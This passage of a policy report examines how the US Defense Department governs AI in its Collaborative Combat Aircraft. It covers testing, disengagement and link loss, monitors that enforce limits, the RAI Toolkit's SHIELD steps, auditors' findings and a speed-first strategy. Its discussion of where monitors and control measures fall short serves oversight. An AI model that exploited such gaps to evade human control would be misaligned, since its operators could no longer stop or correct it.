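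Exercises can expose problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as confusing displays or slow reloading, but they are too short to show how often rare errors occur. At Edwards Air Force Base, ordinary operators rather than engineers or test pilots ran daily flights of the YFQ-44A, including loading weapons and giving it tasks in the air, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Anduril's YFQ-44A Completes First Experimental Testing with Air Force Operators*. MeriTalk reported a multi-day exercise at Creech Air Force Base that included a trial of a faster process for operational testing. In September 2026 the Air Force was preparing to test CCAs and their autonomy software in another exercise, Emerald Flag, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Air Force Prepares To Put Its CCAs To The Test*.

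Software updates raise the question again. The Board pointed out that training an existing model on new data ultimately creates a new model, and that doing so quickly without enough checks risks accumulating errors. Engineers normally respond with regression testing, rerunning old tests to see whether a change has broken something that used to work. With a good simulator, the Air Force could rerun thousands of encounters after every update. Deciding which updates also require new test flights is harder, particularly when one supplier's program replaces another's. The principle calls for testing across a system's "entire life-cycle", but it does not specify which tests must be repeated.

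### Governable

Shanahan told PBS that under this principle "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate" a misbehaving system, but a CCA cannot simply switch off in the air. It would have to hold its fire, break off the task and fly somewhere safe. The Board recommended that AI systems detect when they have moved outside their intended use, and then ask a human for guidance or halt.

The Air Force must decide in advance what the CCA will do if it loses its radio link. An aircraft that always flies home is safer, but an enemy could then remove it from the battle just by jamming its radio. One that carries on may complete its task, but nobody can call it back. The Air Force has promised that a human operator "maintains command and control of the platform at all times", which, taken literally, is impossible while the link is down. The Air Force could still keep its separate promise that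 only a human decides to release a weapon, if the CCA does not fire without approval. The difficult case is a link that fails after the pilot approves a shot but before the missile leaves. A specification would have to state whether that approval expires, and how soon.

Disengagement is probably the most testable duty in the five principles. Evaluators could cut the link at every stage of a mission, send an order to abort during an attack, and time the response. The Air Force ran simulated command checks before the missile shot, but its account does not specify whether they included an order to abort.

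The duty to detect unintended consequences is much harder to test, because it requires a definition of what the designers intended. A separate monitoring program could enforce simple limits, such as the edge of the assigned area or a maximum number of missiles per approval. The Board suggested similar limits on force, modelled on the "circuit breakers" that halt trading on stock exchanges. But a monitor could not reliably tell a bad tactical decision from a good one that looks strange. The Board noted that AI can recommend effective actions that seem unorthodox to humans.

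### Are the principles too vague?

Critics said so as soon as DoD adopted the principles. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies AI in warfare, told Fortune (2020) that they might be "a bit of an ethics-washing project" and that the word "appropriate" could be interpreted in many ways. On 25 February 2020, The Next Web (2020) criticized their "ambiguous language" and objected that they did not restrict how the military could use AI in war. Stumborg and colleagues, who wanted DoD to carry out its principles rather than abandon them, described them in December 2021 as "subjectively defined and thus unactionable". All of these critics were discussing military AI in general.

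According to Inside Defense, DoD officials conceded that the principles were broad and somewhat vague, but promised to do the "hard work" of turning them into contract language and testing measures. The Board had already argued that principles should be flexible enough to lead to more detailed guidance, and it separately recommended benchmarks for measuring how well AI systems perform. It is reasonable to keep the principles general and set the detailed requirements separately. A limit on misidentified aircraft would be irrelevant to payroll software, and a figure that suited a combat jet might be far too strict for a program that predicts when a truck needs repair.

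The reply works only if each programme writes the numbers down. For the CCA, the public figures cover range, cost and fleet size, and the software supplier's full fee depends on whether pilots find its product useful. These all measure value for money, and a CCA could do well on all of them while being poor at recognizing airliners. The programme's internal requirements may include error limits. The Air Force would have good reason to keep such limits secret, since they could help an enemy find weaknesses, but secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the promised numbers exist. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, individually assessed 12 Air Force programmes in its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), but the CCA was not one of them.

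In September 2025, Hayhurst and colleagues wrote that commanders had no means of judging how much risk they took on by using the CCA, or whether the data driving it was ready for combat. They noted that the Army still assessed the readiness of Patriot units by maintenance and equipment replacement, even after the friendly-fire incidents. They proposed seven criteria for CCA data, such as its security and how well the software interprets its surroundings, with levels of risk for each. These ratings would help a commander compare options, but they would not provide an error rate.

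Stumborg and colleagues offer a more direct remedy. They collected 565 questions about risk that a programme office can turn into contract requirements for what the system "shall" do. They also want DoD to make the presence of ethical safeguards a mandatory key performance parameter, the type of requirement DoD considers most essential to a weapon. For the CCA, a limit on misidentification would then be a requirement alongside range and payload. The Air Force could keep the limit classified and still disclose that it exists, who approved it and whether the aircraft met it.

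## What has the Pentagon's AI office done, and what authority does it have over the aircraft?

The CDAO does not appear to have the power to make a limit on misidentification a formal requirement for the CCA. DoD has put it in charge of the AI Ethical Principles across the department, and it writes guidance and offers tools for following that guidance. But the Air Force runs the CCA programme, and the head of the CDAO is not one of the officials who must approve an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09.

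### Who decides on the CCA?

The CDAO succeeded Shanahan's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which DoD closed in 2022. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report to Congress by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the CDAO has the main responsibility for overseeing policy on developing and deploying AI, leads on all Responsible AI matters, and provides services such as training. None of its listed duties gives it the power to stop a weapon. The "components", DoD's term for its military services, agencies and commands, must carry out the policy and find their own staff and money to do so.

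This arrangement makes sense because the Air Force knows far more about air combat than a central office does. But it lets the Air Force decide how strictly to apply the principles to an aircraft it wants to buy quickly. The Air Force awarded the CCA contracts itself and will also choose the main software supplier, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (2026).

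In June 2026 DoD created a much more powerful post to oversee drones. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) makes the manager the "single joint integrator for all unmanned and autonomous system programs". For programmes in the portfolio, the manager decides when development can move to its next stage, sets safety certification standards and can halt fielding.

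The CCA appears to fall outside the portfolio because the memorandum covers only the smaller classes of uncrewed aircraft and exempts current major acquisition programmes. The Maritime Executive's *Pentagon Puts All Drone Programs Under One Office, Except Navy's MUSV* puts the weight limit at about 1,300 pounds, which is very light for a jet that carries air-to-air missiles. The memorandum doesn't name the CCA, but Scanlon (2026) reported in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* that the aircraft stays with the Air Force.

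It is less certain whether the exemption covers the aircraft's software, because the portfolio has a separate category for autonomy and AI software and the Air Force buys mission autonomy separately from the aircraft. But the exemption for major programmes applies to every category, so it probably covers software bought as part of the CCA programme. The manager may still influence the aircraft indirectly, by setting open-architecture standards for all of DoD's unmanned systems and coordinating with exempt programmes on interfaces. The Secretary or Deputy Secretary can also add systems to the portfolio at any time.

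### The Pathway and the Toolkit

The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway, which Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed in June 2022, assigned 64 tasks, called "lines of effort", to offices across the department. The offices were to produce tools, procedures and resources for applying the principles at every stage of an AI system's life. One of the first tasks they completed was appointing or hiring people to lead the work.

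In April 2026, almost four years later, 29 of the 64 tasks were still unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). This count is a crude measure of progress because appointing an official counts as much as developing a difficult test method.

The CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit, one of the Pathway's main products, in November 2023. Its announcement, *Responsible AI Toolkit* (2023), describes the toolkit as "a voluntary process" for aligning AI projects with the principles. The toolkit is a website that has questions for project teams to answer and directs them to more than 70 tools, most of them open-source. The CDAO said that this was an early version and that it did not endorse every tool on the list.

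A team begins with a risk guide that covers how likely each problem is and how serious it would be. *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit* (Johnson and Hanna, 2024) adds that when AI systems are connected, the risk also depends on how much they rely on one another. On a CCA, a recognition error would be more dangerous if the software that plans the attack accepted every label without checking it.

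The team then carries out the SHIELD assessment, whose name is an acronym for six steps listed in the CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary*. The following hypothetical example applies them to a CCA function that identifies aircraft beyond visual range:

1. To "set foundations", the team records what the function is for, which laws and principles apply, and what could go wrong. It writes each risk as a "Statement of Concern", such as "The training data contain few radar tracks of airliners that have left their normal routes."
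2. To "hone operationalizations", it turns that concern into something measurable. It might choose the rate at which the software labels airliners as hostile, and set the highest rate it will accept.
3. To "improve and innovate", engineers add the missing radar tracks to the training data, or make the software answer "unknown" when its confidence is low.
4. To "evaluate status", testers measure the error rate again, including under jamming, and the team decides whether it has dealt with the concern.
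5. To "log for traceability", the team files the data sources, the test results, the software version and the name of whoever accepted the remaining risk.
6. To "detect via continuous monitoring", the Air Force keeps comparing the software's labels with what the aircraft turned out to be. If errors increase after an update, the team reopens the concern.

For each task, the Toolkit also identifies who does the work, who is accountable for it and gives final approval, and who must help, advise or stay informed. For a CCA, this would prompt the Air Force, the aircraft's manufacturer and the software supplier to agree on their responsibilities before an accident, as the Defense Innovation Board had urged.

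But the Toolkit can't make a programme choose a strict limit in the second step. The team sets the number and could set a lenient one under pressure. The "gates" between stages of development are only recommended considerations for moving on. The Toolkit is also voluntary, so a programme office that didn't use it would not be breaking its rules.

In 2024 the CDAO was developing another version for the reviews under Directive 3000.09. Matthew Johnson, the office's acting Responsible AI chief, called it a "voluntary, optional resource" in DefenseScoop's *CDAO shapes new tools to inform Pentagon’s autonomous weapon reviews*. Staff would complete assessments and checklists, then combine the results into a package for the reviewers. They could use the package to show how a weapon met just the requirement on ethical principles or all the requirements. Johnson expected this version to be classified.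 The directive was the first policy to require programmes to demonstrate in a review that they were consistent with the principles, and Johnson's team wanted to learn whether other policies should do the same.

It is unclear whether the CCA programme has used either version. The Aviationist's detailed account of the June 2026 contracts doesn't mention the Toolkit, but this is weak evidence, since a contractor could complete the public version and save the results without announcing it. The programme may also have had no senior review to prepare for, since the directive exempts purely semi-autonomous weapons. When the Air Force awarded the contracts, its secretary, Troy Meink, called the aircraft "semi-autonomous systems", but he may have meant only that they do some things by themselves.

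### What the auditors found

The DoD Office of Inspector General (OIG), the department's internal watchdog, evaluated how the CDAO governs and acquires AI and made two recommendations in a November 2024 report. The OIG closed one after verifying that the CDAO had acted on it. It listed the other as "resolved", which means only that managers had agreed to act or had proposed a solution.

DoD authorized ten Responsible AI posts at the CDAO in 2023, including an AI ethicist, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). The CDAO had filled only three of them by February 2026, according to GAO's October 2026 report and Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). CDAO officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. By February, DoD had counted 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person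 in post, and officials thought the true number of uses was probably higher. DoD's components do most of the Responsible AI work, but three people can't give many of them detailed help.

The Responsible AI Working Council, where the Pentagon's components discuss shared problems, stopped meeting in late 2024 and resumed in August 2025, the month the first CCA prototype flew. CDAO officials said they had other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI. Air Force officials told GAO that they had struggled to obtain other components' practices while building their own oversight system. The council still has no charter defining its members' roles or how often it must meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

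In the summer of 2025, GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI use each. Nine had set up bodies to oversee AI, or had begun to. But four respondents said no requirements for their system matched DoD's Responsible AI tenets, the six priorities it set in 2021. Four had not identified any operational risks, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment. GAO cautioned that ten cases can't represent the whole department.

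Two of the replies describe problems the CCA could easily share. An Air Force respondent said industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or characteristics. Investigators trying to explain a decision by a CCA supplier's software would face the same obstacle. A Marine Corps respondent said Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. Much of the work on CCA targeting is presumably classified, so the public Toolkit may be of little use there unless the CDAO has finished the classified versions it was planning in 2024.

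GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the shortage of Responsible AI staff. DoD agreed to both by email, but GAO still lists them as open and has set no completion date. DoD's record on an earlier recommendation is a reason to be cautious about whether it will follow through. GAO had asked for a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workforce, and DoD partly agreed. In August 2024, DoD said it planned to finish labelling AI jobs by September 2026 but needed more funding. It had given GAO no further information by September 2025. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering DoD to carry out GAO's earlier AI recommendations.

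### Does the push for speed weaken the principles?

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy for turning DoD into an "AI-first" force. The strategy neither names nor repeals the five principles, but it gives a different emphasis to "Responsible AI", which had referred to DoD's programme for putting them into practice. The Department of War (2026) uses the phrase to reject AI models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers' usage policies may limit lawful military applications. Hegseth ordered DoD to put "any lawful use" wording into its contracts for AI services within 180 days.

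These demands are more relevant to chatbots than to the CCA, since a company selling software for air combat is unlikely to prohibit its use in air combat. Other parts of the strategy could affect the aircraft more. The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy, which would include the Pathway and the Toolkit. The Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules not required by statute, is to meet monthly. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy doesn't define alignment, but in AI research it usually means how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend.

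There is a fairly strong case that all this weakens the principles. The board could presumably waive them as well as Directive 3000.09. The law requiring DoD to notify Congress of waivers under the directive might not cover a waiver the board granted on its own authority. The strategy also changes the CDAO's incentives. The office must measure how quickly DoD's leading AI projects deploy and rank many others by "speed and impact", but the strategy sets no comparable measure of safety. Independent testing has become scarcer too. Hegseth cut the civilian staff of DoD's testing office from 126 jobs to 30 in 2025, and Scanlon reports that the office now monitors 15 of about 110 programmes on one fast-track route.

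The CDAO's Responsible AI team had long argued that speed and responsibility are compatible. Johnson and Hanna wrote in 2024 that "not innovating fast enough" carries risks, and that finding problems early removes barriers to adopting AI. This makes sense for the CCA, because a pilot who distrusts the recognition software will check all its labels or stop using it. Rapid updates can also fix a dangerous fault sooner. The strategy includes a project to speed up AI-enabled simulation, which could help provide the thousands of encounters needed to measure rare errors. It also requires documented, modular interfaces, which could make it easier to trace a fault from one company's software to another's.

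The two aims conflict when a deadline arrives before the tests are complete. Suppose a CCA program needs 2,995 simulated encounters without a mistake to meet its error limit, and has completed only 2,000 when the Air Force must choose a supplier. An official who put reliability first would finish the tests or restrict what the software could do. Hegseth's ranking of the risks favours fielding the software. The strategy lists testing and certification among the areas where DoD must remove "blockers", but doesn't specify whether DoD should run the tests faster or run fewer of them. Only running them faster would be compatible with the principles. NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of June 2026, gives the cautious official some support because it requires AI to be reliable and robust.

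### A new superior and a new name

DoD moved the CDAO down the hierarchy in August 2025, before the strategy. The office had reported directly to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, whose predecessor signed the Pathway, and it now reports to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The under secretary is one of the three officials who approve autonomous weapons before development. Hegseth also had the under secretary set up the Barrier Removal Board, so the CDAO's superior helps both to apply the rules to weapons and to remove rules that slow AI down.

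DoD renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). In September, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The new terminology does not change existing AI regulations (Vincent, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, 2026). Cameron Stanley, who runs the office, announced that its existing programmes would continue without interruption.

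The office has nevertheless become harder to examine from outside. By late November its website listed only Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, although earlier versions had listed other officials. Pentagon spokespersons did not give Vincent an updated account of the office's structure. A former US military official told Vincent that without transparency there was "a real risk of AI being misused or misapplied". The website does not show who leads the Responsible AI work, or whether the seven posts vacant in February still exist.
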